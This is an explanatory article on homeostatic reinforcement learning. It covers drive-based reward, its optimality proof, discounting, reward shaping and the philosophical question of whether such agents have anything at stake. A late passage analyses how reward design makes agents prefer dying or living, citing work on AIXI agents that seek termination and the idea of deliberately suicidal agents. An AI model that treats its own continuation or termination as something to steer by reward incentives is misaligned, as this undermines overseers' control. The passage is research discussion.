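# Homeostatic reinforcement learning and whether it gives learned policies something at stake

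## Policies, bodily needs and having something at stake

Homeostatic reinforcement learning is a method for training artificial agents, and also a theory of how animals learn, in which reward depends on the state of the agent's own body. The agent is rewarded when an internal quantity such as stored energy or temperature moves towards a set value, and penalised when it drifts away. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other internal quantities within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined the two in a mathematical account of animal behaviour, and engineers have since used the same kind of reward in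 simulated agents and robots.

The method also bears on the old philosophical question of whether anything can matter to a machine. Food matters to an animal because the animal would die without it, and it is hard to find anything that matters to a computer program in the same way. Some researchers hope that an agent that has to regulate internal quantities would have needs of its own, and so something at stake in what it does. Critics reply that a designer still chose the quantities and their targets.

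### The reinforcement-learning loop

Suppose a small wheeled robot operates in a yard with a few charging pads. Driving drains its battery and heats its motors. Standing still lets the motors cool, but the electronics still draw a little power. To keep working, the robot has to find a pad and recharge without overheating on the way.

The robot's sensors take readings several times a second. Some are about the yard (a camera image, the distance to the nearest wall) and some are about the robot itself (battery charge, motor temperature). An agent's sensing of its own internal state is called interoception. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent senses to what it does. In this robot, it would be a neural network that takes in the readings and outputs wheel speeds. The wheels turn, the robot's situation changes, and a formula called the reward function converts the result into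 a single number, the reward, before the cycle repeats.

Learning aims at more than the next reward. The usual target is the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward now. A policy that scores well on this measure will include actions that slightly reduce reward early on, such as a detour that heats the motors, when the detour leads to a charging pad soon enough.

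Training changes the policy so that its return goes up. In the kind of training Keramati and Gutkin use as an illustration, the learning algorithm compares the reward an action brought with the reward it had predicted. It uses the difference, called the reward prediction error, to revise the value it assigns to that action, and the agent comes to favour actions with higher values.

Engineers often train a policy network, freeze its numbers, copy them onto the machine and let it run. The machine no longer has to compute a reward, because the reward was needed only for training. If the frozen policy drives the robot off a ledge, the policy's numbers don't change. Some agents keep learning while they work, so a failure can change their policies. But freezing is common enough that Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, complain about robots whose bodies serve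 mainly as an interface for executing precomputed policies.

### Setpoints and viability boundaries

The physiologist Walter Cannon introduced the word homeostasis about a century ago, building on Claude Bernard's work on the body's internal environment. The most relevant version for machines came from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who went through Cannon's examples one by one in *Design for a Brain* (1952). One example is blood glucose, which should not fall below about 0.06 per cent, or the tissues starve of their chief source of energy, and should not rise above about 0.18 per cent. If it drops below roughly 0.07 per cent, the body releases adrenaline, which makes the liver convert some of its reserves to glucose, and the animal also gets hungrier. If the level rises too high, the pancreas secretes more insulin and the kidneys excrete the surplus glucose.

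Ashby generalised from such cases to what he called essential variables. These are quantities so closely tied to an animal's survival, and to one another, that a marked change in any of them sooner or later changes the others. For example, a man whose systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will soon be dead, while shortening his hair from four inches to one is a trivial change. Ashby thought an experimenter could find the essential variables without any prior theory, by pushing each quantity away from its normal value and watching whether the disturbance fades or instead grows until the animal has turned into something very different. On this account, survival means that no essential variable leaves its limits, and behaviour is adaptive if it keeps the variables within those limits.

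He applied the same standard to learned behaviour, so his account suits reinforcement learning well. A kitten that has never met a fire may walk straight onto it, or sit so far away that it stays cold. An experienced cat settles where its skin stays comfortably warm, and moves when the fire flares or dies down. Whatever changed in its brain, the cat now regulates its skin temperature through its behaviour, which it did not do as a kitten.

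Ashby's limits are an example of a viability boundary, the limit of the internal states beyond which the body stops working. In a simulation, the program ends the episode (one run of the task) at this boundary. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the designer picks certain internal quantities, the regulated variables, and a preferred value for each, called its setpoint. The drive is a single number that measures how far the regulated variables are from their setpoints, and it is zero when they are all at their setpoints. Ashby's definition of survival needs boundaries but no setpoints, because any state inside the limits counts as survival.

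Animals may not have setpoints in the engineer's sense. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, trace the textbook picture of a body correcting its deviations from a fixed target to the cyberneticists, and argue that Bernard and Cannon had a much broader idea of how organisms maintain themselves. They also review physiologists' criticisms of the textbook picture. The temperature a body defends rises in fever and falls in hibernation. The physiologist Andrej Romanovsky denies that the brain region usually credited with regulating body temperature compares it with a stored target. He instead describes a "balance point" at which many separate control loops happen to settle.

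There is no such doubt about the robot, because its setpoints are numbers in a file, such as 80 per cent charge and 40 °C. A programmer could change the 80 to a 30 in a few seconds, but this would not move a physical robot's viability boundary. Its motors stop when the battery is empty, and the insulation on their windings fails at a certain temperature, whatever the setpoints are. In a simulated robot, the designer writes the boundary as well.

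### The thermostat

A thermostat regulates temperature. Ashby observed that if someone changes its setting, the temperature follows, with the set temperature "treated as if it were a goal". Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow went further in a 1943 paper that Bechtel and Bich discuss. They proposed that purposeful behaviour simply is behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which a mechanism detects a deviation from a target and acts to reduce it. The philosopher Hans Jonas objected in 1953 that this leaves out the larger system in which the feedback mechanism operates, and that the goals come from that system. The larger system is the organism in a living thing, and in a house it presumably includes the people who live there.

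When a thermostat fails, the room gets cold, but the thermostat is no worse off. One stuck in the "off" position will last as long as one that works. A hard enough frost might crack the casing, but the device's survival doesn't depend on whether the room is at 20 °C or 15 °C. Regulating a variable therefore isn't enough to give a system a stake in the outcome.

### What an organism stands to lose

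The most developed account of the missing ingredient comes from the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that treats cognition as part of the activity by which a living body maintains itself. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, present the account as a procedure in which an observer intervenes on one process at a time and notes the effects on the others. Some interventions only change another process, as turning up a thermostat changes the temperature at which a room settles. Others stop it, as unplugging the air conditioner stops temperature regulation. If stopping process A also stops process B, then A enables B, and the observer draws an arrow from A to B.

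A system is operationally closed when each of its processes enables, and depends on, other processes in the system. In a living cell, for example, the membrane keeps catalysts from drifting away, which enables the reactions inside, and those reactions produce the components that repair the membrane. An operationally closed system can still depend on outside things that don't depend on it, as a plant depends on the sun.

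Closure alone is too easy to achieve. Di Paolo and Thompson point out that even the cells of a cellular automaton (a grid of simple units, each of which updates according to its neighbours) can achieve it by holding one another in equilibrium. So they also require the processes in a system to be precarious, meaning that they would run down if the system stopped sustaining them. A process that would continue without the system because something outside supports it is not precarious, even if the system had been helping to sustain it. A system that is both closed and precarious is always decaying, and lasts only because its parts keep compensating for one another's decay.

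These two conditions distinguish a system that persists from one that falls apart, but they do not yet allow it to do better or worse while it persists. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, added adaptivity, a system's capacity to detect that it is drifting towards its viability boundary and to act to turn back. The full definition, reproduced in *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), a paper on artificial agency, requires this capacity to operate only in some circumstances and only when the system is close enough to the boundary. The system must then distinguish movements towards the boundary from movements away from it, and turn the former into the latter, or at least bring them closer to the latter, before it crosses. The usual example is a bacterium that swims towards compounds it can metabolise and away from ones that interfere with its metabolism.

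Enactive writers use this to distinguish intrinsic norms from imposed ones. An intrinsic norm is a standard of success that arises from a system's own organisation, which must meet the standard to persist. Finding sugar counts as success for the bacterium because it dies without sugar, whether or not a biologist ever observes it. An imposed norm is a standard that someone else sets for the system. Twenty degrees is the right temperature for the thermostat because somebody turned the dial to 20.

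### The puzzle, and the homeostatic proposal

By these standards, an ordinary learned policy has no more at stake than the thermostat. Suppose the designer had rewarded the robot with one point for every piece of litter it picked up. If the robot collected no litter, its return would be zero. A low return leads the algorithm to change the policy's parameters during training, but has no effect during use. In both cases, the policy lasts as long as somebody keeps the file.

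Rafiee and Sutton ask whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour and, separately, whether the criteria it uses come from the agent. A controller like the thermostat registers how far it is from its target at each moment. A reinforcement-learning agent can go further and assess a whole course of action by its effects, including delayed ones. But in both cases the criteria come from outside, through a target or a reward function. Rafiee and Sutton want artificial intelligence to take up enactive ideas, but they say that no artificial agent yet has norms that arise from its own organisation.

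Homeostatic reinforcement learning changes where the reward comes from. Keramati and Gutkin proposed it because theories of reinforcement learning did not explain how a brain constructs reward, while models of bodily regulation could explain an impulse to eat but not how an animal turns that impulse into a strategy for an uncertain world. They defined the reward of an outcome as the amount by which it reduces the drive. A charging pad is then worth a lot to the robot at 20 per cent charge and nothing at 80, where further charging would bring a penalty.

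Homeostatic reward appeals to people who want artificial agents with a point of view of their own. *The Problem of Meaning* describes the goal as engineering agents that are the source of their own values, needs and goals, and notes that machines which physically produce and maintain themselves have proved difficult to build. Homeostatic reward looks like an easier approach. It ties success to the agent's internal state, and an agent that learns from it may come to turn back from its viability boundary much as an adaptive organism does. The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio would go further and expose the controller itself to what happens to its body. But someone other than the agent still chooses the setpoints, so the norm may still be imposed.

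Simulations raise another difficulty. A simulated battery runs down because a line of code subtracts from a variable at each step. Di Paolo and Thompson regard such a decay function as at best a partial model of precariousness, and insist that a model of an autonomous system is not itself autonomous. On their view, a simulated forager could help researchers test ideas about need, but it would not itself need anything.

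### Three things that might be maintained

The physical robot differs from the thermostat in an important way, because it regulates the charge that drives its own wheels and powers the computer that runs its policy, whereas the thermostat regulates the air around it. If the robot fails badly enough at this, it stops. It is less clear what exactly it has then failed to maintain. Rafiee and Sutton leave a version of this question open when they ask whether self-maintenance in an artificial agent should mean "battery state, hardware integrity, or learned competence".

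In the foraging robot these are the regulated variable, the body and the policy, and one can easily fail while the others stay intact. If the robot misjudges a trip, its battery may run flat far from a charging pad. The chassis is still sound and the policy is still in memory, so the robot can resume foraging after somebody carries it to a pad. If a wheel bearing is wearing out, the body deteriorates, but no regulated variable tracks the wear, so charge and motor temperature can both sit at their setpoints and the drive at zero. An engineer might also overwrite the policy with a worse one while the robot is fully charged and in perfect repair. The robot has then lost its competence, but the drive will not reflect this until the robot sets off and fails to find its way back to a pad.

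The policy can also outlast both of the others. If a lorry crushes the robot, an engineer can load a copy of the network from a server into a new chassis.

Nothing like this is possible for the bacterium. Its metabolism uses sugar to repair its membrane and rebuild the machinery that finds more sugar, so if it starves for long enough it loses the metabolism, the membrane and the machinery. The robot has at least a small loop of the kind that enactive writers look for, because charge keeps the policy running and the running policy brings in more charge. But when the battery dies, the policy only stops running. The numbers that make it up remain intact without the robot having to maintain them.

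## Reward as the reduction of a bodily deficit

The idea that animals learn to do whatever relieves their bodily needs is older than reinforcement learning. The American psychologist Clark Hull built a theory of behaviour on it in 1943. On his account, a body that departs from its best state has a need, the need produces a drive, and the animal learns to repeat whatever reduces the drive. A hungry rat that finds food at the end of an alley runs down the alley more readily the next day because eating left it less hungry.

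Hull's drive-reduction theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but experimental results then counted against it. Animals eat and drink before they are short of food or water. Rats quickly learn to run down an alley for milk they can drink, but not for milk delivered straight into their stomachs, although both relieve the deficit. People work for money, which doesn't itself relieve a bodily deficit. Animals also explore new places when doing so meets no obvious bodily need.

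Roboticists found the idea useful anyway, because a robot's battery level behaves somewhat like an animal's blood sugar and a machine with several drives can switch between tasks without a programmer telling it when. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) traces early versions to Lola Cañamero, who used internal variables and drives in 1997 but not reinforcement learning. Sandra Gadanho and John Hallam soon gave a learning agent internal variables that included hunger, pain from collisions, restlessness when it made no progress, and a temperature that rose when it worked its motors hard.

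George Konidaris and Andrew Barto turned drives into reward signals that existing learning algorithms could use. In *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System* (2006), they put a robot's drives on a comparable scale and weighted each one by the current level of its variable and by a priority that the robot could adjust over its lifetime. This lets a resource that is hard to find start to matter earlier. In a yard with one charging pad and plenty of shade, for example, charge would come to matter more than cooling.

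Other models multiplied a fixed reward by the animal's level of deprivation, so a pellet was worth twice as much to an animal twice as deprived. Keramati and Gutkin point out that the reward in these models keeps growing with the size of the meal, even beyond what the animal needs.

### The drive function

Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), replaced these rules with a single measure of how far the body is from its setpoints. Each regulated variable h has a setpoint h*, and its deviation is the distance between the two. The drive is the m-th root of the sum of the n-th powers of the deviations:

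D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

H stands for the whole internal state, and the sum has one term for each regulated variable. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it:

rₜ = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

For the foraging robot, let one unit of charge be ten percentage points and one unit of temperature be 5 °C, with n = 4 and m = 2. The setpoints are 80 per cent charge and 40 °C, so a robot at 40 per cent charge has a charge deviation of 4, and motors at 55 °C have a temperature deviation of 3. With these exponents, the drive equals the square of the deviation when only one variable is off its setpoint.

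| What happens | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charge deficit falls from 4 to 3 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Charge deficit falls from 2 to 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Charge deficit falls from 4 to 3 while the motors are 3 units too hot | 18.36 | 12.73 | 5.63 |
| Motors cool from 3 units too hot to 2 while the charge deficit is 4 | 18.36 | 16.49 | 1.87 |
| Charge goes from 1 unit below the setpoint to 2 above | 1 | 4 | −3 |

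A robot at 40 per cent charge gets a reward of 7 for gaining ten points of charge, while a robot at 60 per cent gets only 3. If the first robot's motors are hot, its reward drops to about 5.6, because charging doesn't cool them. Cooling the motors by 5 °C would give it a reward of less than 2, so the reward favours correcting the larger deficit first, without anyone having to write a priority for charge into the robot's code. Charging from 70 per cent to full gives a reward of −3, because it overshoots the setpoint by more than the original shortfall.

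If n is larger than m, a unit of charge is worth more to an emptier battery. If m is larger than 1, one need reduces the reward for satisfying another. The 2014 paper therefore requires n > m > 1. The 2011 paper prints the condition as m > n > 2, which can't be right for this formula, since it would make food less rewarding to a hungrier animal. The 2014 paper also says mistakenly that the drive becomes Euclidean distance when m and n are both 1. With several variables, that choice adds up the deviations. Euclidean distance needs m = n = 2, as the 2011 paper and *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) both state.

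Keramati and Gutkin wanted exponents that would reproduce some well-known facts about animals. Rats do more work for larger helpings of food, and when they are hungrier. Thirst weakens animals' learned responses for food, and a shortage of calcium reduces their appetite for phosphorus. Animals also tend to prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, as the robot would. From a deficit of 4, two units of charge for certain give it a reward of 12, while an even chance of four units or none gives it 16 or 0, an average of 8.

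The agreement with these facts is weaker evidence than it looks because the exponents are free parameters. One reviewer of Keramati and Gutkin's first draft complained that the quantitative results seemed to come from tuning unconstrained parameters. The published paper makes some predictions that are easier to falsify, such as that an animal should find a helping that badly overshoots the setpoint unrewarding. The multiplying models do not predict this.

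### Objections to Hull

When reward depends on the internal state, the learning algorithm has to keep track of that state too. Docking at the same pad may give the robot a reward of 7 in the morning and -3 in the afternoon, so an algorithm that stores a single value for docking will be wrong some of the time. Keramati and Gutkin therefore treat each combination of internal and external state as a separate situation. In theory this lets the algorithm find the best policy, but the number of combinations grows too fast for this to be practical. A hundred positions in the yard, a hundred levels of charge and a hundred temperatures already make a million situations. Keramati and Gutkin suggest an approximation that uses the structure of the problem, and later researchers have used neural networks.

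Adding a learning algorithm also resolves most of the objections to Hull. Money and other things that don't reduce a drive by themselves become valuable because the algorithm passes value back from a meal to whatever predicts it.

An agent rewarded for reducing deficits can also learn to anticipate them. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, rats received a cue each day before an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature dropped significantly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats became warmer than normal. The simulated agent could respond to the cue by warming itself or by doing nothing. Unlike an agent that reacts only to a present deficit, it learned to warm itself before its temperature fell. This first pushed it away from its setpoint,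 but it learned to do so because the early warming made the later fall smaller.

One proposal in homeostatic reinforcement learning is that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate what a food will do to the body, and calculates reward from that estimate. On this account, milk delivered directly to the stomach reduces the deficit but produces no reward, while saccharin produces reward without reducing the deficit. The theory therefore guarantees stability only if the estimates are right on average, and they may not be for very palatable food.

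Exploration remains a problem for the theory. Keramati and Gutkin say that it covers only rewards tied to a regulated variable, and that novelty and the company of others have no obvious one.

### Why maximising reward keeps the drive low

The central result of the theory is that an agent that collects as much discounted reward as possible also keeps its discounted drive as low as possible. The proof needs only school algebra. Suppose the robot starts with drive D₀, passes through internal states with drives D₁, D₂ and so on, and arrives at its setpoints at step w. Its discounted return is

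G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … + γ^(w−1)(D_(w−1) − D_w)

The total to keep low is the discounted drive,

S = D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + … + γ^(w−1)D_w

In the expression for G, D₁ appears twice, once as −D₁ and once as +γD₁, which together make −(1 − γ)D₁. D₂ appears as −γD₂ and +γ²D₂, which make −(1 − γ)γD₂. The same happens with every later drive except D_w, which appears only once. But D_w is zero, because the robot has reached its setpoints. So

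G = D₀ − (1 − γ)S

Every policy starts from the same D₀, and 1 − γ is positive when γ is less than 1, so the path with the highest return is the one with the lowest discounted drive.

The published proof assumes that every path ends at the setpoint, although the paper states the result for policies in general. A path that stops somewhere else leaves a remainder:

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)S − γʷD_w

For a robot that runs for a long time, the remainder is negligible as long as the drive can't grow without limit. With γ at 0.9, the factor γʷ is below 0.00003 after a hundred steps. After five steps it is still 0.59, so an episode that ends early with a flat battery needs separate treatment.

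The proof doesn't depend on the exponents or on D describing a body. If D is the number of pieces of litter in the yard, the drop in D is one point for each piece the robot picks up, which is the ordinary litter reward. The same proof then shows that maximising this reward minimises the discounted amount of litter. In general, it shows that a reward defined as the fall in some quantity will make an agent keep that quantity low. Whether a low value is good for the robot depends on how well the designer chose D. A reviewer of the revised paper made much the same complaint, that Keramati and Gutkin had built the link between reward and stability into their definition of drive.

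### Why γ has to be less than 1

Suppose the robot has a charge deficit of 4 and can choose between two pads. At the near pad, its deficit goes 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. The far pad charges faster, but getting there uses up charge first, so the deficit goes 4, 5, 3, 1, 0. The drives are 16, 9, 4, 1, 0 for the near pad and 16, 25, 9, 1, 0 for the far one. With γ = 0.9, the near pad gives a return of 14.66 and the far pad 12.61, so the robot learns to use the near one.

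When γ is 1, both pads give a total reward of exactly 16. Each intermediate drive is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and the total is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. The robot's total would be the same even if its battery fell to 1 per cent on the way, because the later recharge would offset the whole penalty.

Keramati and Gutkin conclude from this that animals have to value future rewards less to keep their bodies stable. That would explain why animals discount, but it depends on defining reward as a reduction in drive, which creates the problem that discounting fixes. If the designer instead penalized the robot at each step by the drive itself, the undiscounted penalties would total 14 for the near pad and 35 for the far one, so the robot would have reason to prefer the near pad without any discounting.

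One of the reviewers reached a similar view for a different reason. The argument about paths assumes that an animal could take any of them, including one on which its body temperature rises to 45 °C and comes back down, but an animal that reached 45 °C would die. The reviewer thought it more plausible that animals discount future rewards because the future is uncertain.

The role of γ is easier to see next to a result by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell from 1999. They studied reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to speed up learning, and asked which additions leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer was to give every state a number, called its potential, and to add γ times the potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. If the potential is the drive with a minus sign, the added reward is

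D(t) − γD(t + 1)

This looks almost the same as the homeostatic reward, D(t) − D(t + 1), but used alone it is useless for training, because the discounted sum equals D₀ for any path that ends at the setpoint and for any endless path on which the drive stays bounded. Both pads would give 16 again, even with γ at 0.9, and so would every other policy that gets the robot to its setpoint.

The homeostatic reward equals this shaping term minus (1 − γ)D(t + 1). All of the robot's preference for one policy over another therefore comes from a small penalty on the drive at each step, a tenth of the drive when γ is 0.9 and a hundredth when it is 0.99. The shaping term affects how quickly the robot learns, since it gives immediate feedback when the robot docks, but it does not change which policy is best. Multiplying D(t + 1) by the missing γ would leave only the shaping term, and the reward would then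 give the robot no reason to prefer any policy. Yoshida and colleagues mention the connection with shaping in passing, and it probably deserves more attention.

### Drive and surprise

Keramati and Gutkin also connect the drive to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy theory, which holds that organisms act to minimise surprise. Surprise here means the negative logarithm of the probability of finding the organism in its present state. A fish on dry land is in a surprising state because fish are rarely found there, whether or not the fish feels surprised.

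Evolution has confined each species to a limited range of internal states. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the probability of finding an animal in internal state H is proportional to e^(−D(H)). Taking the negative logarithm gives

surprise = D(H) + a constant

Subtracting one drive from another cancels the constant, so the reward for an outcome equals the fall in surprise. If recharging from a deficit of 2 to a deficit of 1 gives a reward of 3, the new state is e³ (about 20) times as probable as the old one.

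This works because Keramati and Gutkin assumed a probability distribution with the right shape. For an animal, the distribution is at least a claim about how often healthy members of the species are hungry or cold, which a biologist could check. The foraging robot has no evolutionary history, so a programmer would have to derive the probabilities from the drive function. The two theories also differ in that Friston's has the brain minimise surprise directly, with no separate notion of reward, whereas Keramati and Gutkin's agent has to calculate a reward to learn. A reviewer who said he had devised the free-energy principle objected that free parameters such as n, m and γ undermine the claim that Keramati and Gutkin's theory identifies the best behaviour.

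Keramati and Gutkin use a similar translation to answer doubts about whether bodies have setpoints. Even if body weight merely settles where opposing processes balance, one can describe the system with an energy function that is lowest at that weight and treat the function as the drive. A setpoint may then be only an observer's summary of what the body does.

### Continuous time

In the original theory, the internal state changes only when the agent acts, so an agent that reached its setpoint could stop acting and stay there forever. Discounting also depends on the number of actions instead of elapsed time, so a reward two actions away loses the same amount of value whether the actions take a minute or a day. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) rewrote the theory for a body that keeps changing while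 the agent does nothing, as the robot's battery drains when it stands still.

In their version, the reward at any moment is the rate at which the drive is falling. V is the discounted reward from now on, and J is the discounted drive from now on, both added up continuously over an endless future. Integration by parts then gives

V = D + ln(γ) J

where D is the present drive. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the policy with the highest V has the lowest J. With γ at 0.9 the logarithm is about −0.105, close to the −0.1 that multiplies the discounted drive in the step-by-step proof. Laurencon and colleagues assume that the internal variables stay within bounds, which makes the remainder vanish in the distant future. They therefore don't need the agent to finish at its setpoint, and for a robot that has to recharge every day this is the more useful form of the theorem. It still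 assumes that the agent never dies.

The drive is the Euclidean distance from the setpoints, so if charge is the only variable off its setpoint, gaining ten percentage points of charge earns the same reward at 20 per cent as at 60. A lower battery level makes the same gain more rewarding only when another variable is also off its setpoint.

Their agent starts with its drive function and readings of its deviations, but no knowledge of how its body works. One neural network learns to predict how the body and the surroundings will change, and another learns to estimate J. At each step the agent usually picks the action with the best predicted combination of low drive now and falling J, but occasionally picks one at random. Laurencon and colleagues left out Konidaris and Barto's priority weights on the grounds that an agent can learn from experience which resources are hard to reach. After training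 in a simulated enclosure, the estimated J for an agent short of one resource was lower near the source of that resource, as a useful estimate should be.

Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, ran a simpler test with two resources whose setpoints were 1 and 2. By 6,000 steps the agent was starting to hold the first resource near its setpoint, by 8,000 it was approaching the second, and by 14,000 its behaviour had levelled off. Early in training its internal stores fell below zero without ending the simulation, so the agent learned to regulate a body that could not fail in this way. The agent also had muscular fatigue and sleep fatigue, which stopped it from running or walking when they exceeded hard-coded thresholds, but fatigue did not count towards the drive. The researchers present the algorithm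 as a proof of concept and did not compare it with other methods.

### What the designer has to supply

Yoshida and colleagues present the theory as an answer to what reward is. They argue that reward is interoceptive, because it comes from changes in the agent's own internal state. The drive function can differ from Keramati and Gutkin's formula, as long as it has its minimum at the setpoint and rises in every direction away from it.

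Researchers disagree about how to classify homeostatic reward. Yoshida and colleagues liken it to intrinsic motivation, such as curiosity, because the agent computes both kinds of reward internally. Moerland and colleagues group it with extrinsic motivation because homeostatic reward depends on particular resources, such as food, while an agent can get rewards for curiosity anywhere.

Interoceptive reward does save the designer some work. Nobody has to tell the foraging robot that charging pads are good, that they are better when the battery is low, or that shade is worth a detour on a hot day. Yoshida and colleagues go further and describe the method as learning without a reward system defined outside the agent's body. In a robot, however, the body supplies only the readings, and a programmer still writes the function that turns them into reward, which is why critics call its norms imposed.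 For the foraging robot, the designer has to supply:

1. The regulated variables, here charge and motor temperature but not bearing wear.
2. A setpoint for each variable. Keramati and Gutkin keep setpoints fixed, though they suggest that setpoints which move with experience might explain drug tolerance.
3. The units or weights that make the variables comparable. If one unit of temperature were 1 °C instead of 5 °C, motors at 55 °C would have a deviation of 15, and the recharge that earned 5.6 would earn about 0.4.
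4. The shape of the drive function, including n and m. Keramati and Gutkin's formula makes ten points too much charge exactly as bad as ten points too little, which may not suit a real battery.
5. The discount factor, and the length of time over which it applies once.
6. The sensors that measure the regulated variables, and the choice of readings that the policy receives. If the reward depends on a prediction of what an outcome will do to the body, as it may with taste, the designer also has to supply the prediction or a way of learning it.
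7. The body. In a simulation, the designer writes down how fast the battery drains, how much a pad restores and how quickly the motors heat up. For a physical robot, the designer chooses the parts and physics does the rest.
8. The available actions and the learning algorithm, including how often the robot tries something at random.
9. The starting states and the rule for ending an episode, which together with the reward function determine what running out of charge costs the robot.

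## Where the objective and survival come apart

An agent can die while its drive is near zero or live for a long time while its drive is high. The proof that maximising reward keeps the drive low does not account for this, because it assumes that the agent either reaches its setpoint or lives forever. A robot whose battery runs out halfway across the yard does neither, and the return from its last trip depends on how the designer scores the end of an episode.

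### What dying is worth

The simplest rule is to count every reward after death as zero. But when reward is the fall in drive, a robot whose drive never changes also gets zero reward at every step, so dying at drive D has the same value as staying at D forever.

Suppose the robot starts at drive 8 and γ is 0.9. The table compares this reward with a simpler one, which at each step is the negative of the new drive.

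| What happens on the next step | Return when reward is the fall in drive | Return when reward is minus the drive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dies at drive 10 | −2 | −10 |
| Moves to drive 10 and stays there for ever | −2 | −100 |
| Moves to drive 9 and stays there for ever | −1 | −90 |

When the reward is the fall in drive, the robot gets a higher return from living on at 9 than from dying at 10, but the same return from dying at 10 as from living on at 10. The remainder in the earlier proof, −γʷD_w, has the same meaning, since it equals what the robot would go on to lose by staying at D_w for ever.

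This rule deters the robot from running its battery flat. An empty battery is eight units below the setpoint, which makes a drive of 64, and dying there counts as badly as staying there for good. The rule doesn't deter accidents. If the robot drives off a ledge with 80 per cent charge and cool motors, it dies at drive zero, and its return is the same as if it had stayed at its setpoints for ever. No real robot can stay at its setpoints, because its battery drains. If it starts there and then alternately loses and regains one unit of charge, its rewards are −1, 1, −1, 1, and so on, for a return of about −0.53. If it goes off the ledge at once, its return is 0, which is higher. A penalty of 1 for ending the episode would reverse this ranking, but the designer has to think of adding it.

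Discounting weakens the deterrent too. Suppose a shortcut immediately lowers the drive from 4 to 3 and holds it there, but on the fiftieth step the battery fails and the robot dies at drive 64. The final reward is −61, which shrinks to about −0.35 after discounting. Adding the initial reward of 1 gives the shortcut a score of 0.65. Staying at drive 4 forever scores 0, so the robot takes the shortcut.

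Keeping the drive low can also harm the body if the designer has left an important variable out of the drive. In their 2025 overview, Yoshida and colleagues describe an infection that raises an animal's temperature. The fever moves the animal away from its normal temperature but helps its immune system recover, which reduces the total deviation in the long run. An agent learns to tolerate the fever only if the state of its immune system counts towards the drive. If temperature were the only regulated variable, the agent would learn to cool itself and might prolong the infection.

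### Punishing the drive itself

The right-hand column of the table shows a more serious problem. If the robot dies at drive 10, it receives a single penalty of 10. If it lives on at drive 9, it receives a penalty of 9 at every step, which comes to 90, so it does better by dying. Even living on at drive 2 would bring a total penalty of 20. The robot would do better by staying alive only if it could hold its drive below 1.

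This reward is a natural choice. Laurencon and colleagues describe an older family of negative-feedback models, related to control theory, that punish deviations directly. It also looked like the better choice for the robot with two charging pads, since it favoured the safer route without any discounting. For an agent that discounts the future, the two rewards rank every policy the same way unless the agent can die.

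One remedy is to add a constant reward for every step the robot survives. With a bonus of 10 a step, dying at drive 10 scores 0 and living on at drive 9 scores 10, so the robot stays alive. But living on at drive 11 scores −10, so the robot would again prefer to die at 10. The bonus has to be large enough for the worst conditions the designer wants the robot to endure.

Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference to an agent that can't die, but *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) showed how much it matters when the agent can die. The paper studies AIXI and some related agents. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn any computable environment, though no real computer could run it. For these agents, death means that observations stop. If an agent gives the only two possible next observations probabilities of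 70 and 20 per cent, the missing 10 per cent is its estimate of the chance that it is about to die.

Martin and colleagues proved that such an agent behaves as if death were a state that it could never leave and that gave a reward of zero. The proof splits the expected return into futures in which the agent lives and futures in which it dies, and time after death adds nothing to the return. From this they derived two results about an agent that already knows how its environment works. If rewards are never negative and some other action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it at once. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore makes death the best possible outcome instead of the worst.

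Their agent receives no reward on the step that kills it, whereas the robot in the table is penalized on its last step, which is why the robot would still choose to live if its life were comfortable enough. When reward is the fall in drive, it can be positive or negative, so neither result settles what the robot would do. Its choice depends on the drive at which it would die and the drives it could reach by living. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest making an agent suicidal on purpose, so that it would destroy itself before becoming dangerously capable, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

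Some experimental evidence favours rewarding the fall in drive. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, used deep reinforcement learning to train an agent that had to move its body through continuous low-level motor control. They compared reward definitions from previous studies and found that the difference in drive performed best. The way it scores death and its immediate feedback during learning may each have helped, but the ranking alone doesn't show which mattered.

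### Rewarding survival directly

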